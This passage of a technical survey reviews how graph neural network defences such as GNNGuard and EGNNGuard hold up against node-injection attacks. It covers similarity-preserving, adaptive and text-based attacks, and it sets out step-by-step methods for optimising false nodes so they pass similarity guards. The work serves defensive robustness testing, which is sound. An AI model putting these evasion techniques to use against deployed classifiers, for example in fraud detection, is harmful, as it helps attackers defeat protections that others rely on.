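Averaged over the five similarity-preserving attacks on Cora, GNNGuard scores 44.1% and RGAT 49.6%. If we again use the undefended GCN's overall average of 36.62% as its score under these attacks, GNNGuard recovers at most about 15% of the lost accuracy and RGAT at most about 27%, compared with 97% and 89% under ordinary attacks. The 15% and 27% are upper limits because 36.62% is probably a little low for these attacks.

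A guarded model can be less accurate under attack than an unguarded one. In the targeted test on Arxiv, PGD with the similarity reward reduced GNNGuard's accuracy to 13.94%, while an unguarded GCN with layer normalisation kept 28.91%. This is possibly because the guard cuts some genuine edges and keeps the false ones, so injected nodes make up a larger share of the target's neighbours. Layer normalisation may also account for part of the difference.

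The results for 800 chosen targets on the two largest graphs vary more between attacks. Each cell shows the best guard under the ordinary and then the similarity-preserving version:

| Attack | Aminer | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 53.16% → 34.62% | 92.44% → 56.44% |
| MetaGIA | 48.97% → 41.12% | 92.40% → 46.75% |
| AGIA | 50.50% → 35.94% | 91.62% → 80.69% |
| TDGIA | 51.34% → 25.78% | 92.19% → 78.16% |
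| ATDGIA | 50.87% → 22.50% | 91.25% → 64.09% |
| Features-only classifier | 32.80% | 70.69% |

Two of the five attacks lower the best guard's score below the features-only score on Aminer, and three do so on Reddit. The scores are more reliable than the attack names beside them, because Chen and colleagues' detailed tables for these two graphs and Arxiv list the same scores with the names AGIA, TDGIA and ATDGIA in a different order.

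### What the attacker gives up

Attacks that keep injected nodes similar to their targets do somewhat less harm to models without a guard. The difference depends on the graph, but it is about 1.5 points on both Cora and Citeseer. On Cora, an unguarded GCN with layer normalisation averages 61.5% accuracy under the ordinary attacks and 63.0% under the similarity-preserving versions. On Citeseer, the averages are 39.2% and 40.6%.

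On Computers, preserving similarity weakens the attack on unguarded models much more. An unguarded graph attention network with layer normalisation scores between 7 and 20 points higher under the similarity-preserving versions, while GNNGuard's accuracy falls by a further 17 to 31 points. Linked products on Computers often have dissimilar features, which may make it harder to find false nodes that are both harmful and similar to their neighbours.

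An attacker who does not know whether the victim uses a guard might choose an attack by its average effect over many models. Chen and colleagues report average accuracy over all 38 of their models for 40 combinations of attack, graph and target set. Adding the similarity reward lowers this average in 39 combinations, by up to 10 points, and leaves it unchanged in the other. However, 12 of the 38 models contain a guard. If guards are rarer than that in real systems, the ordinary attack would compare more favorably.

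### How far these results carry

The attackers in these experiments had large budgets. On Aminer, the false edges increase the graph's edge count by only 0.26%, but if they all lead to the 800 targets, each target gains about nine false neighbours, and an average node there has fewer than nine links before the attack. On Reddit, the budget allows 37 false neighbours per target, compared with about 100 links for an average node. Chen and colleagues also varied the numbers of nodes and edges and found that the similarity reward kept its overall advantage, but they leave attacks with small budgets to future work.

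Choosing targets by the surrogate's confidence or at random may also make attacks look stronger. In their benchmark, Ngo and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much less often on targets chosen by their number of links than on targets chosen in either of these ways. They warn that current attacks may be less effective on real networks, where nodes have many more links on average.

The attacker could also set each feature to any value within the permitted range. This assumption suits numerical features, such as those in Chen and colleagues' version of Cora, better than word lists. It may be unrealistic where a feature records something a new account cannot fake, such as its age.

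However, the attacker relied on a surrogate model and had no access to the guard or its threshold. The attack in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) needs no surrogate. It queries the victim model and uses a Bayesian method to generate features that preserve the graph's homophily. The paper claims strong results against both guarded and undefended models, which would mean that an attacker can make injected nodes resemble their targets without making the attack much less harmful.

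Chen and colleagues set the guards' thresholds using ordinary PGD, which also put the defenders at a disadvantage. A defender who tuned against a similarity-preserving attack might choose a higher threshold and lose less accuracy under attack but more on clean data.

The attack can work even when label homophily is low. In Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages, only 26% of edges join nodes with the same label, but nodes have an average feature similarity of 0.62 to their combined neighbours. The similarity reward lowered the best guard's accuracy under ATDGIA from 61.95% to 36.93%, below the features-only classifier's 50.15%. On Squirrel, a similar but larger graph, the biggest drop was only about 4 points, from 35.66% to 31.51% under TDGIA. The features-only classifier scored 32.51% there, so using the graph could add little accuracy.

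### NICKI, an attack on one class

*Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning* (Sharma, Kukreja and colleagues, 2023) tested guards against a poisoning attack called NICKI, which aims to make the model assign members of a target class to a base class. In a network of financial transactions, for example, the attacker might want the model to label fraudulent users as legitimate.

NICKI has a basic version and a disguised one. In the disguised version, the false nodes start with links and features typical of the base class, and the attack then optimises them while penalising large changes to those features. The attack assumes that the false nodes enter the training set with base-class labels, so the disguise must also convince whoever assigns the labels.

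Sharma and colleagues gave their attacker a much smaller budget than Chen and colleagues did. The number of false nodes is a small percentage of the number of nodes in the target class, and the basic budget allows each one about as many links as an average node. The reported accuracies fit a test set with 359 target-class papers on Cora and 380 on Citeseer, so an attack at 3% uses roughly a dozen false papers. These are the accuracies on the target class:

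| Graph and model | Clean | Basic, 3% | Basic, 10% | Disguised, 3% | Disguised, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 81.89% | 67.41% | 43.45% | 74.09% | 71.03% |
| Cora, GNNGuard | 44.84% | 37.88% | 18.38% | 22.28% | 15.59% |
| Cora, EGNNGuard | 81.61% | 74.93% | 40.38% | 55.15% | 8.63% |
| Citeseer, GCN | 73.95% | 66.32% | 55.00% | 71.31% | 73.16% |
| Citeseer, GNNGuard | 89.73% | 67.63% | 34.21% | 34.21% | 0% |
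| Citeseer, EGNNGuard | 72.89% | 68.68% | 4.73% | 4.73% | 0% |

The guards make the disguised version of Sharma and colleagues' attack much more damaging, although the paper concludes that guards do not affect the attack. At 10% on Cora, the disguised version lowers the undefended GCN's score by 11 points and EGNNGuard's by 73. On Citeseer, it barely harms the GCN, but it stops both guarded models from recognising any papers in the target class. EGNNGuard helps a little against the basic version at 3%, scoring 7.5 points above the GCN on Cora and 2.4 above it on Citeseer.

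GNNGuard's results on Cora are weak evidence because its clean accuracy on the target class is 37 points below the GCN's. Other studies found a much smaller drop across Cora as a whole, so the model may have been badly configured or poorly suited to that class. EGNNGuard's clean accuracy is within about a point of the GCN's on both graphs, so its collapse under attack is stronger evidence.

To explain the collapse, Sharma and colleagues compared how similar connected nodes were before and after the attack. On Citeseer, the disguised attack made neighbours more alike overall, and on Cora it concentrated the similarities around one value. They believe the guards therefore removed genuine edges and kept false ones, but they do not report how many of each were cut. The false training labels could also have caused the collapse. A model that comes to mislabel every paper in a class may have learned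 a wrong boundary between classes, which removing edges would not correct.

HAO did much less damage in the same experiments than in Chen and colleagues' tests. AGIA with HAO lowered EGNNGuard's accuracy on the Cora target class from 81.61% to 76.88% at 3% and to 78.83% at 10%. TDGIA with HAO did not lower its accuracy on Citeseer. Sharma and colleagues give two reasons. They had cut HAO's features down to fit their tighter limit, and HAO was designed for evasion, so its injected nodes were not optimised to stay effective after retraining. On Cora, the reduced version even lowered the similarity between neighbours, which suggests that HAO depends heavily on freedom to set features.

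An attack can preserve similarity and still do little harm. Sharma and colleagues also tested GANI, which uses a genetic algorithm to create inconspicuous false nodes. It barely changed the distribution of similarities, but at 10% on Cora it lowered EGNNGuard's accuracy by less than one point.

*Devil's Hand* (2025) describes a poisoning attack on graph-learning protocols in which users add noise to their own data before sharing it. The paper finds no significant change in cosine similarities after the attack and concludes that the attack is highly resistant to homophily-based defences. This suggests that a guard would have trouble finding the false edges, but measuring how much accuracy a guarded model loses under the attack would require testing one.

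## Testing a guard against an attacker who knows about it

When Zhang and Zitnik submitted GNNGuard to the NeurIPS conference in 2020, one of the four reviewers objected that they had not tested it against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. No proof guarantees that GNNGuard works, and attackers who take such defences into account often break them easily. The reviewer argued that nobody could tell whether GNNGuard would be useful in practice until its designers had made a serious attempt to break it, and suggested three ways to try:

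- reward Mettack for adding edges between nodes with similar representations;
- change node features so that false edges pass the similarity check;
- put GNNGuard's importance weights into the model that Mettack attacks, so that the attack optimises against the guarded model.

Chen and colleagues' similarity reward resembles the first two suggestions, applied to injected nodes. Their attacker had no access to the guard, so their results do not show how much harm an attacker could do by optimising against it.

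### Seven defences tested again

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, ran this kind of test on GNNGuard and six other defences. They sorted 49 published defences by strategy and chose the seven before running any experiments, usually taking the most cited of each kind. They then adapted existing attacks to each one:

| Defence | What it does | How the attack allows for it |
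|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Removes edges between nodes with few shared features | Considers only edges that the filter would keep |
| SVD-GCN | Keeps the largest components of the adjacency matrix | Estimates how much of each false edge the decomposition would keep |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaner graph while training the model | Skips a slow part of the training and optimises against several models with different random seeds |
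| GRAND | Trains on many random variations of the features | Uses fewer variations and repeats the same random choices |
| RobustGCN | Represents nodes as probability distributions | Attacks the model directly, with a small numerical adjustment for poisoning |
| GNNGuard | Reweights and removes edges by cosine similarity | Computes gradients for removed edges too |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the mean over neighbours with a soft median, which gives outliers less weight | Compares each node with all others, so that every possible edge has a gradient |

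Mujkanovic and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model, its parameters, the data and the defence. The attacker may add or delete edges but not inject nodes or change features. They used five random splits each of Citeseer and Cora ML, another version of the Cora citation graph. In attacks on the whole test set, the attacker could change up to 15% of the edges. In attacks on single nodes, they chose 120 targets per split, and the attacker could change up to twice as many edges as the target had.

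Compared with attacks designed for an undefended GCN, the adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others did about the same. SVD-GCN did worst, and its accuracy on Cora ML fell below 24% after the attacker changed only 2% of the edges.

Mujkanovic and colleagues name only GRAND and the soft-median model as keeping some of their advantage over an undefended GCN, and only in some settings. GNNGuard therefore appears to be among the defences that did little or no better than that GCN. They plot the comparison as curves and don't give GNNGuard's accuracy as a number, so the share of lost accuracy it recovered can't be taken from their results.

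Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned the undefended GCN for robustness as well as clean accuracy, which made it a stronger baseline than in most studies. Tuning improved the GCN substantially, but they found no settings that clearly improved GNNGuard. Some of the advantage earlier studies found for guards may therefore have come from comparing them with a poorly tuned GCN.

The strongest attacks on GNNGuard added edges between nodes with very similar features, presumably to pass its cosine check. They also deleted more edges than attacks on most other defences. A node-injection attacker cannot delete edges but can choose the features of the injected nodes, so an adaptive injection attack on GNNGuard could do more or less harm than these attacks.

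They also tested a simpler guard on ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of about 169,000 papers. The guard removes edges between nodes with low cosine similarity once, before the model runs. It gave some protection against an attack designed for an undefended GCN, but under an adaptive attack the guarded model was slightly less accurate than the undefended GCN. The test used a single random seed.

Few real attackers know everything about a model, so ordinary attacks remain relevant. But the accuracy left after any attack is only an upper limit on what the guard can guarantee, because a better attack may lower it further. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark uses only attacks transferred from other models, so it doesn't establish what a guard can guarantee either.

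### Designing an attack for a particular guard

The toy example shows what an attacker gains by knowing the guard. When the guard took a plain mean of the remaining neighbours, as RGAT does, the attacker needed two nodes at (1, 3) to change the label of the target at (1, 0).

An attacker who knows that the threshold is 0 can use a node at (0.1, 3) instead. This node passes with a cosine similarity to the target of only 0.03, and it does more harm than a node at (1, 3). One such node lowers the margin from 0.70 to −0.02 and changes the label.

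GNNGuard's weighting gives the same node less than 1% of the total weight, and the margin falls only to 0.65. The most harmful single node against GNNGuard is near (1.5, 3), and the attacker still needs four such nodes. An attack designed for one guard can therefore make another look stronger than it is.

A hard cut-off can also make a guard look robust by disrupting the gradient that most attacks rely on, which measures how a small change in each feature would affect the model's errors. If the guard has cut all of a false node's edges, small changes to the node's features don't affect the honest nodes, so the gradient is zero. The attack then stops, even if a larger change would have got the node past the guard.

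Mujkanovic and colleagues avoided this by changing how GNNGuard applied its cut-off of 0.1 so that it no longer suppressed the gradients for removed edges. They also raised a constant in one of GNNGuard's divisions from 0.000001 to 0.01 to keep the calculation stable. They used these changes only while designing the attack, which they then tested on the complete defence.

The loss that the attack maximises also matters. An attack that maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, may waste its budget on nodes that are already misclassified. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.01 for one node and 0.51 for another. Lowering the first probability to 0.001 raises cross-entropy by 2.3 but doesn't change the predicted label. Lowering the second to 0.49 causes a new error but raises cross-entropy by only 0.04. Mujkanovic and colleagues mostly used losses based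 on the gap in score between the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong one, including a loss that levels off once a node is clearly misclassified.

A defender can adapt their method to injected nodes as follows:

1. Start from false nodes that already work against other models, including similarity-preserving ones.
2. Optimise the features through the guarded model itself, using its own similarity measure and threshold. While doing so, replace the hard cut-off with a smooth function, such as a steep sigmoid, so that removed edges still have a gradient.
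3. Use a loss that gives little reward for nodes the model already misclassifies.
4. For a few targets, also search without gradients by trying every permitted link for a false node and keeping the most harmful one. In Mujkanovic and colleagues' tests on single nodes, a search of this kind over edge changes was often the strongest attack.
5. Repeat the attack with different step sizes and starting points.
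6. Restore the hard cut-off, measure accuracy on the complete guard, and keep the most harmful result at each budget.

The work needed to attack a guard varies widely. Mujkanovic and colleagues took about half an hour to develop a first working attack on Jaccard-GCN and three days to develop one on SVD-GCN.

They also published the altered graphs from their attacks as a quick first test for new defences. A defence that fails on these graphs is not robust, but one that passes must still be tested with an attack designed for it. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the attack designed for a model did more harm than any attack transferred from another single model. SVD-GCN would pass part of the test if the published graphs did not include those designed against it. The graphs contain no injected nodes, so they are a limited test of a guard against injection.

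### A test procedure

A defender can use six steps to judge a reported accuracy recovery or measure a new one. Each step catches a mistake that would make a guard look better than it is.

1. **Compare the guard with an undefended GNN and a features-only classifier.** Tune the undefended model as carefully as the guarded one, or the guard may get credit for a weak baseline. The features-only classifier reveals when ignoring the graph would be more accurate than guarding it, as happened on Cora under similarity-preserving attacks.
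2. **Put clean accuracy in the same table, measured on the same nodes.** This prevents the mismatch in Zhang and Zitnik's targeted results and exposes a guard that resists attacks by cutting every edge, as GNNGuard did on Chameleon.
3. **Use at least three budgets.** State the number of false nodes, the links allowed to each and the permitted features. A guard that works against ten false nodes may fail against fifty, and the recovered share is unreliable when the attack is very weak.
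4. **Run ordinary, similarity-preserving and adaptive attacks.** An ordinary attack catches faults in the code, such as a softmax that gives removed edges their weight back. A similarity-preserving attack shows whether the guard works only against false nodes that look unusual, and an adaptive attack shows whether it resists someone who has designed false nodes to exploit its particular weaknesses.
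5. **Report the lowest accuracy as well as the average, for each guard separately.** An average can hide one attack that defeats the guard. Taking the best of several guards under each attack hides the failures of all of them, because a defender has to choose a guard before knowing which attack will come.
6. **Repeat everything on at least five splits and retrain the models each time.** This shows whether a difference is larger than chance variation. It also matters for poisoning, because some of Mujkanovic and colleagues' early attacks on ProGNN worked only when the victim trained with the same random seed.

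The results might look like this (the numbers are invented, and the percentages in the first column are false nodes as a share of the original nodes):

| Condition | Undefended GNN | Guarded GNN | Features-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.0% | 84.2% | 62.0% |
| Ordinary attack, 1% | 66.0% | 83.9% | 62.0% |
| Ordinary attack, 3% | 45.0% | 83.5% | 62.0% |
| Similarity-preserving attack, 1% | 67.0% | 74.0% | 62.0% |
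| Similarity-preserving attack, 3% | 47.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Adaptive attack, 1% | 66.0% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| Adaptive attack, 3% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 62.0% |

The undefended model has no guard to adapt to, so its accuracy is the same under ordinary and adaptive attacks. Averaged over all six attacks, the guarded model scores 69.2% and the undefended one 56.0%, so the guard recovers 46% of the lost accuracy. In the worst case, it recovers 16% at the smaller budget and only 5% at the larger one. Results from ordinary attacks alone would show almost complete recovery.

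Mujkanovic and colleagues combine the results for different budgets into one number. They plot the lowest accuracy at each budget and measure the area between that curve and the accuracy of a features-only classifier:

$$\text{area} = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db$$

Here $c(b)$ is the lowest accuracy at budget $b$, $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the features-only accuracy, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the two are equal. The area is then rescaled so that 0% corresponds to the features-only classifier and 100% to perfect accuracy. The measure also suits node injection.

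In the invented example, the guard helps only slightly against an attacker who knows about it. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 16.8 for the guarded model and 14.3 for the undefended one. The guarded model falls below the features-only classifier when false nodes reach about 1.6% of the original number of nodes, compared with 1.4% for the undefended model.

### When false nodes must contain readable text

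In most injection attacks, the attacker sets a false node's numerical features directly. But on a citation network, the attacker would have to upload a paper, and the defender's software would turn its text into features. *Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of the damage remains when false nodes must have actual text. The experiments used evasion attacks on a GCN, and each was repeated ten times.

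In one attack, they optimised the false nodes' features and then used a second model to convert those features back into text. In another, they asked GPT-3.5 to write text for papers unlike their neighbours. The feature-level column below shows the strongest of several attacks on each graph, while both text columns use MetaGIA to place the links:

| Graph | Clean | Feature-level attack | Text recovered from features | Text written by GPT-3.5 |
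|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.19% | 31.14% | 65.77% | 80.81% |
| Citeseer | 75.93% | 21.45% | 65.11% | 73.32% |
| PubMed (citations) | 87.91% | 38.32% | 58.56% | 77.50% |

The feature-level attack lowered accuracy on Cora by 56 points. Converting its features into text reduced the drop to about 21 points, and the resulting text was incoherent. Text generated by GPT-3.5 was readable but lowered accuracy by only about 6 points.

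Much of the harm disappeared because most combinations of features do not correspond to any normal text. On Cora, the features of the recovered text had an average cosine similarity of 0.14 to the features the attacker wanted. Adding the similarity reward raised this to 0.67, because features closer to those of real papers are easier to turn back into text. The recovered-text figures in the table are for attacks that use this reward.

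A third attack, WTGIA, did much more damage by first choosing which of 500 listed words each false paper should contain, then asking a language model to write a text with those words. On Cora, one version lowered the GCN's accuracy from 86.48% to 48.32%.

Lei and colleagues also calculate how many harmful words such a paper can contain and still pass a similarity guard. Suppose the target contains $k$ listed words, the false paper may contain $m$, and the guard keeps an edge if the cosine similarity is greater than $c$. If the two papers share $a$ words, their cosine similarity is $a/\sqrt{mk}$. The false paper therefore needs slightly more than $c\sqrt{mk}$ shared words and can use the rest of its allowance for words typical of other subjects:

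$$b_{\max} = \max\big(\lfloor m - c\sqrt{mk}\rfloor,\ 0\big)$$

If the target has 18 listed words and a false paper has 20, a threshold of 0.1 requires only two shared words, so the false paper's other 18 can be harmful. Raising the threshold to 0.4 reduces that number to 12. The calculation leaves out neutral words, since it assumes that every word points either to the target's subject or to another one.

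EGNNGuard's accuracy fell sharply in Lei and colleagues' tests as they allowed more words per false paper. However, a 10% drop on Cora and Citeseer required false papers with about as many listed words as the wordiest real ones, or more. Checking how many listed words a paper contains might therefore catch some of the false papers that pass the similarity test. The 10% figure appears to refer to the guarded model, since an unguarded GCN loses far more under WTGIA.

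The language models also left out more of the required words as the list grew, and on Cora and Citeseer the attack did the most harm with about 50 words. Lei and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Newer models may be able to include more of the words in a coherent text, so this limit needs testing again.

WTGIA depends heavily on how the defender turns text into features. When Lei and colleagues replaced the word list with GTR, a language model that produces numerical features, the same false papers lowered accuracy only from 87.19% to 78.15%. An attack using text recovered from GTR features was also weaker against a word-list model, which kept 84.85% accuracy. An attacker who can find out or guess the defender's method would not face this obstacle, so a test should include both attackers who know the method and attackers who don't.

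The defender can also ask a language model to label a paper from its own text alone, and the accuracy of these predictions is another version of the features-only floor. Without any labelled examples, the language model that Lei and colleagues tested reached 67.90% on Cora and 89.80% on PubMed this way. When it also read the neighbours' text, WTGIA lowered the model's accuracy from 78.64% to 74.81% on Cora and from 89.80% to 89.30% on PubMed. These small losses do not show how well the language model would resist an adaptive attack, because WTGIA was designed against a GNN.

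### Recent attacks and benchmarks

A defender can add newer attacks to the test procedure. A guard tested against *GRAPHTEXTACK*, whose false nodes contain text, should compute similarity from the features that the deployed language model produces. Kohli and Sikdar's one-query attack, PEANUT, is a useful test of an attacker with little access. If the model labels whole graphs, the test should also check that the guard deletes isolated false nodes. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* describes another black-box attack. The damage these three attacks do to an undefended model does not show how much accuracy a guard would recover.

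Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroGAR*, tested 13 zero-shot graph models, which train on some graphs and then label the nodes of a new graph without any labelled examples from it. Some of the models use a GNN to make predictions. Others give a language model either a written description of the graph or "graph tokens", which are numerical summaries that take the place of words in its input. The attacks include WTGIA, with between 30 and 120 false papers on Cora. These are the average losses as percentages of each model's clean accuracy, over six graphs and three budgets:

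| Type of model | Edge changes | Text changes | Node injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | 18.37% | 8.28% | 19.22% |
| Language model with the graph as text | 3.10% | 21.19% | 0.69% |
| Language model with graph tokens | 2.45% | 20.27% | 7.01% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models lose so little accuracy to node injection because injected nodes leave the target's own text unchanged. The same models lose about a fifth of their accuracy when an attacker rewrites the text of some nodes. Replacing a GNN with a language model may therefore reduce the harm from node injection but increase the harm from text changes.

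The averages hide large differences between models. Of the four GNN-based models, ZeroG lost 41.59% under injection, while the other three lost between 9% and 13%. Without ZeroG, the average would be about 12% instead of 19.22%. Among the language models that read the graph as text, Llama 3.1 gained 3.74% on average and Vicuna lost 7.82%. At the highest budget on Cora, Vicuna's accuracy dropped from 57.20% to 45.57%, so a defender who relied on the 0.69% average could badly misjudge a particular model.

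Relative losses also need to be read alongside clean accuracy. OFA, a GNN-based model, labelled only 0.27% of the nodes correctly on a clean graph of children's books. Under injection this fell to 0.12%, a relative loss of more than half. GraphCLIP's accuracy on Cora fell by 17 percentage points, from 63.10% to 45.94%, but its relative loss was only 27%.

Zhang and colleagues designed the injection attack against a GCN and then applied it to all 13 models. The results therefore compare how well the models resist a transferred attack. An attacker who wrote the false nodes' text to mislead a language model might do more harm than the 0.69% reported.

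Zhang and colleagues tested GNNGuard only under changes to edges, on Cora and Citeseer, with up to five changes per target. Replacing the original GNN with GNNGuard generally did not improve robustness, and it substantially reduced the clean accuracy of the GNN-based models. They suggest that a fixed similarity rule may not transfer to a new graph with a different pattern of similarities. In their setting, the defender also has no labelled nodes from the new graph to tune the threshold. They ran every experiment with a single random seed, so small differences between the guarded and unguarded models could be due to chance.

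## Combining a guard with other defences

An injected node that resembles its target passes a similarity test, so the next defence has to limit the harm its message does to the target. Layer normalisation and adversarial training both do this. Randomly deleting parts of the graph and taking a vote over the resulting predictions can also prove that some attacks will fail, but in tests with a clean training graph it lowered clean accuracy almost to that of a classifier that uses only node features.

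### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation rescales each node's representation so that its values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i - m}{s} + b_i$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the node's own values, and $g_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers that start at 1 and 0, respectively.

In the toy example, a false node at (2, 6) had twice the effect of one at (1, 3). After layer normalisation, both become (−1, 1), while the target and its three honest neighbours all become (1, −1). With a plain mean and no guard, the attacker now needs five false nodes instead of one or two to change the label, however extreme their features. Real papers have hundreds of features, so the attacker has many more directions to choose from.

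Chen and colleagues added layer normalisation before the first GNN layer, between the layers, or in both places. Normalising before the first layer limits the raw features, while normalising between layers limits representations that false neighbours have already affected.

Normalising before the first layer may also change what the guard measures. If the guard compares the normalised features, its cosine similarity becomes a correlation, and the value for the target and the node at (1, 3) drops from 0.32 to −1. A threshold chosen for raw features may then cut the wrong edges. Chen and colleagues give no separate thresholds for their normalised guards, so a mismatched threshold may explain why layer normalisation in both places lowered GNNGuard's clean accuracy on Cora from 83.61% to 79.56%. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point on Citeseer and Computers and rose by 3.6 points on the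 Aminer targets.

### Adversarial training with FLAG

FLAG is an efficient form of adversarial training that changes the features of the training nodes slightly, in whatever direction most increases the model's errors. The model then learns to give the correct labels anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{|\delta| \leq \epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(A, X + \delta),\, y\big)$$

$A$ is the graph, $X$ the features, $y$ the labels and $\theta$ the model's weights. $\delta$ is the change to the features, and $\epsilon$ is its limit. FLAG approximates the inner maximum by taking many small steps, and it also uses each step to improve the weights.

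For a simple linear score $w \cdot x$, the worst change lowers the score by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Training therefore favours models that classify nodes correctly by a wider margin. This helps against false nodes that pass the guard, because they also shift the target's averaged features. In the toy example, GNNGuard let through one node at (1, 3), which lowered the target's margin by 0.22. A model with a large enough margin would keep the correct label after several such shifts.

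Chen and colleagues ran FLAG with a step size of 0.001, using 100 steps on Cora, 50 on Citeseer and 10 on the other graphs. Each feature could move by only about 0.1, 0.05 or 0.01 during training, whereas an attacker can set a false node's features anywhere in the permitted range. FLAG also adds no false nodes to the training graph, so it prepares a model less well than training on graphs that contain injection attacks. Each step requires another pass through the model, which slows training but not prediction.

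The effect on clean accuracy depends on the graph. Adding FLAG to a GCN with layer normalisation in both places raised clean accuracy from 84.47% to 86.37% on Cora, but lowered it from 66.88% to 64.41% on the Aminer targets.

Both additions can reduce accuracy on graphs with low homophily. Chen and colleagues found this on Chameleon and Squirrel with large FLAG steps and with layer normalisation before the first layer. So they halved the step size, took only 10 steps and left the models with early normalisation out of the comparison.

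### What the strongest combinations keep

Of Chen and colleagues' 38 models, 23 belong to their most robust group, which mostly combines two or more defences. Only 10 of the 23 contain a guard. This table gives the best clean score in the group, then its best score under whichever similarity-preserving attack (one using the harmonious adversarial objective) left that score lowest. The guards used alone faced the same attacks:

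| Graph and targets | Combined, clean | Combined, lowest | Guards alone, lowest | Features-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, all test nodes | 87.29% | 75.25% | 42.18% | 61.75% |
| Citeseer, all test nodes | 75.87% | 71.22% | 60.91% | 65.55% |
| Computers, all test nodes | 93.32% | 84.60% | 74.77% | 84.14% |
| Arxiv, all test nodes | 71.40% | 63.57% | 45.59% | 52.49% |
| Computers, 800 nodes | 92.83% | 77.15% | 69.96% | 84.11% |
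| Arxiv, 800 nodes | 72.09% | 39.47% | 36.06% | 52.49% |
| Aminer, 800 nodes | 66.97% | 28.91% | 22.50% | 32.80% |
| Reddit, 800 nodes | 97.13% | 84.94% | 46.75% | 70.69% |

When the attack covers all test nodes, the combined models are more accurate than the features-only classifier, though by less than half a point on Computers. When the attack concentrates on 800 targets, the combined models are less accurate than that classifier on three of the four graphs.

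Each figure is again the best score from a group of models, so the two figures in the same row may come from different models. On Cora, the clean score of 87.29% comes from RGAT with FLAG and extra layer normalisation, which falls to 65.48% under its worst similarity-preserving attack. The 75.25% score comes from EGNNGuard with FLAG and layer normalisation in both places. That model scores 83.48% on clean data, and a different attack lowers it to 69.49%.

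The Arxiv result for all test nodes is more dependable. GNNGuard with layer normalisation in both places scores 71.15% on clean data and never falls below 63.57%. In the targeted test on the same graph, a GCN with FLAG and layer normalisation between the layers, but no guard, scores 39.47%. RobustGCN with no additions does slightly better under that attack, at 40.81%.

### How much the guard contributes

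On Cora, a GCN with both additions does almost as well against similarity-preserving attacks as a guard with both. In this table "LN" means layer normalisation in both places, and each average covers five attacks:

| Model on Cora | Clean | Ordinary attacks, average | Similarity-preserving attacks, average | Similarity-preserving attacks, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 83.61% | 83.33% | 44.11% | 39.87% |
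| GNNGuard, LN | 79.56% | 79.46% | 69.60% | 63.02% |
| EGNNGuard, FLAG | 85.56% | 85.29% | 57.63% | 48.54% |
| EGNNGuard, LN and FLAG | 83.48% | 82.73% | 75.02% | 69.49% |
| GCN, LN | 84.47% | 61.45% | 62.95% | 55.62% |
| GCN, LN and FLAG | 86.37% | 73.09% | 73.82% | 69.86% |
| RobustGCN, FLAG | 86.21% | 71.45% | 74.60% | 70.30% |

EGNNGuard with both additions is 31 points more accurate than GNNGuard alone under similarity-preserving attacks and almost as accurate on clean data. Using the undefended GCN's overall average of 36.62%, as before, gives EGNNGuard with both additions a recovered share of at most about 79%, compared with 15% for GNNGuard alone. The GCN with the same additions but no guard reaches 77%.

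The guard still raises average accuracy under ordinary attacks by 9.6 points, but it lowers clean accuracy by 2.9 points. By the earlier break-even formula, adding EGNNGuard to a GCN that already has both additions is worthwhile on Cora if more than 23% of predictions are made under ordinary attacks. If all the attacks preserve similarity, this threshold rises to 71%. The threshold for adding EGNNGuard to an undefended GCN is only 1.9%.

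Cora is an unfavourable case for the guard. The next table makes the same comparison on other graphs, with both additions in every model and the lowest accuracy over all ten attacks, ordinary and similarity-preserving:

| Graph and targets | GCN, clean | GCN, lowest | EGNNGuard, clean | EGNNGuard, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, all test nodes | 86.37% | 69.25% | 83.48% | 69.49% |
| Citeseer, all test nodes | 75.67% | 56.36% | 75.44% | 64.00% |
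| Computers, all test nodes | 93.22% | 52.34% | 91.04% | 84.60% |
| Arxiv, all test nodes | 71.40% | 55.99% | 69.50% | 58.27% |
| Arxiv, 800 nodes | 71.75% | 27.47% | 71.22% | 34.19% |
| Aminer, 800 nodes | 64.41% | 27.53% | 58.06% | 28.91% |

The guard helps most on Computers, where it raises worst-case accuracy by 32 points and lowers accuracy on clean data by 2.2. On Citeseer it raises worst-case accuracy by 7.6 points and lowers clean accuracy by only 0.2. On Aminer it raises worst-case accuracy by 1.4 points but lowers clean accuracy by 6.4. A defender therefore needs to test the other defences both with and without the guard.

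Adding more defences to a guard does not always improve its accuracy. On Citeseer, RGAT with extra layer normalisation and no FLAG keeps at least 70.32% accuracy under all ten attacks, six points more than EGNNGuard with both layer normalisation and FLAG. Its clean accuracy of 74.82% is almost the same as that of RGAT alone. Adding FLAG to a guard that already had layer normalisation reduced its lowest accuracy from 63.57% to 58.27% on Arxiv and from 77.47% to 68.00% on the Reddit targets. Chen and colleagues trained with only 10 FLAG steps on these graphs, so the drops may reflect that setting more than adversarial training in general.

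All ten attacks optimised their false nodes against a plain GCN. An adaptive attacker could optimise them against the guard, the normalisation and the adversarially trained weights together, so the true worst-case accuracy of these combinations is probably lower than measured.

### A guarantee from random deletion

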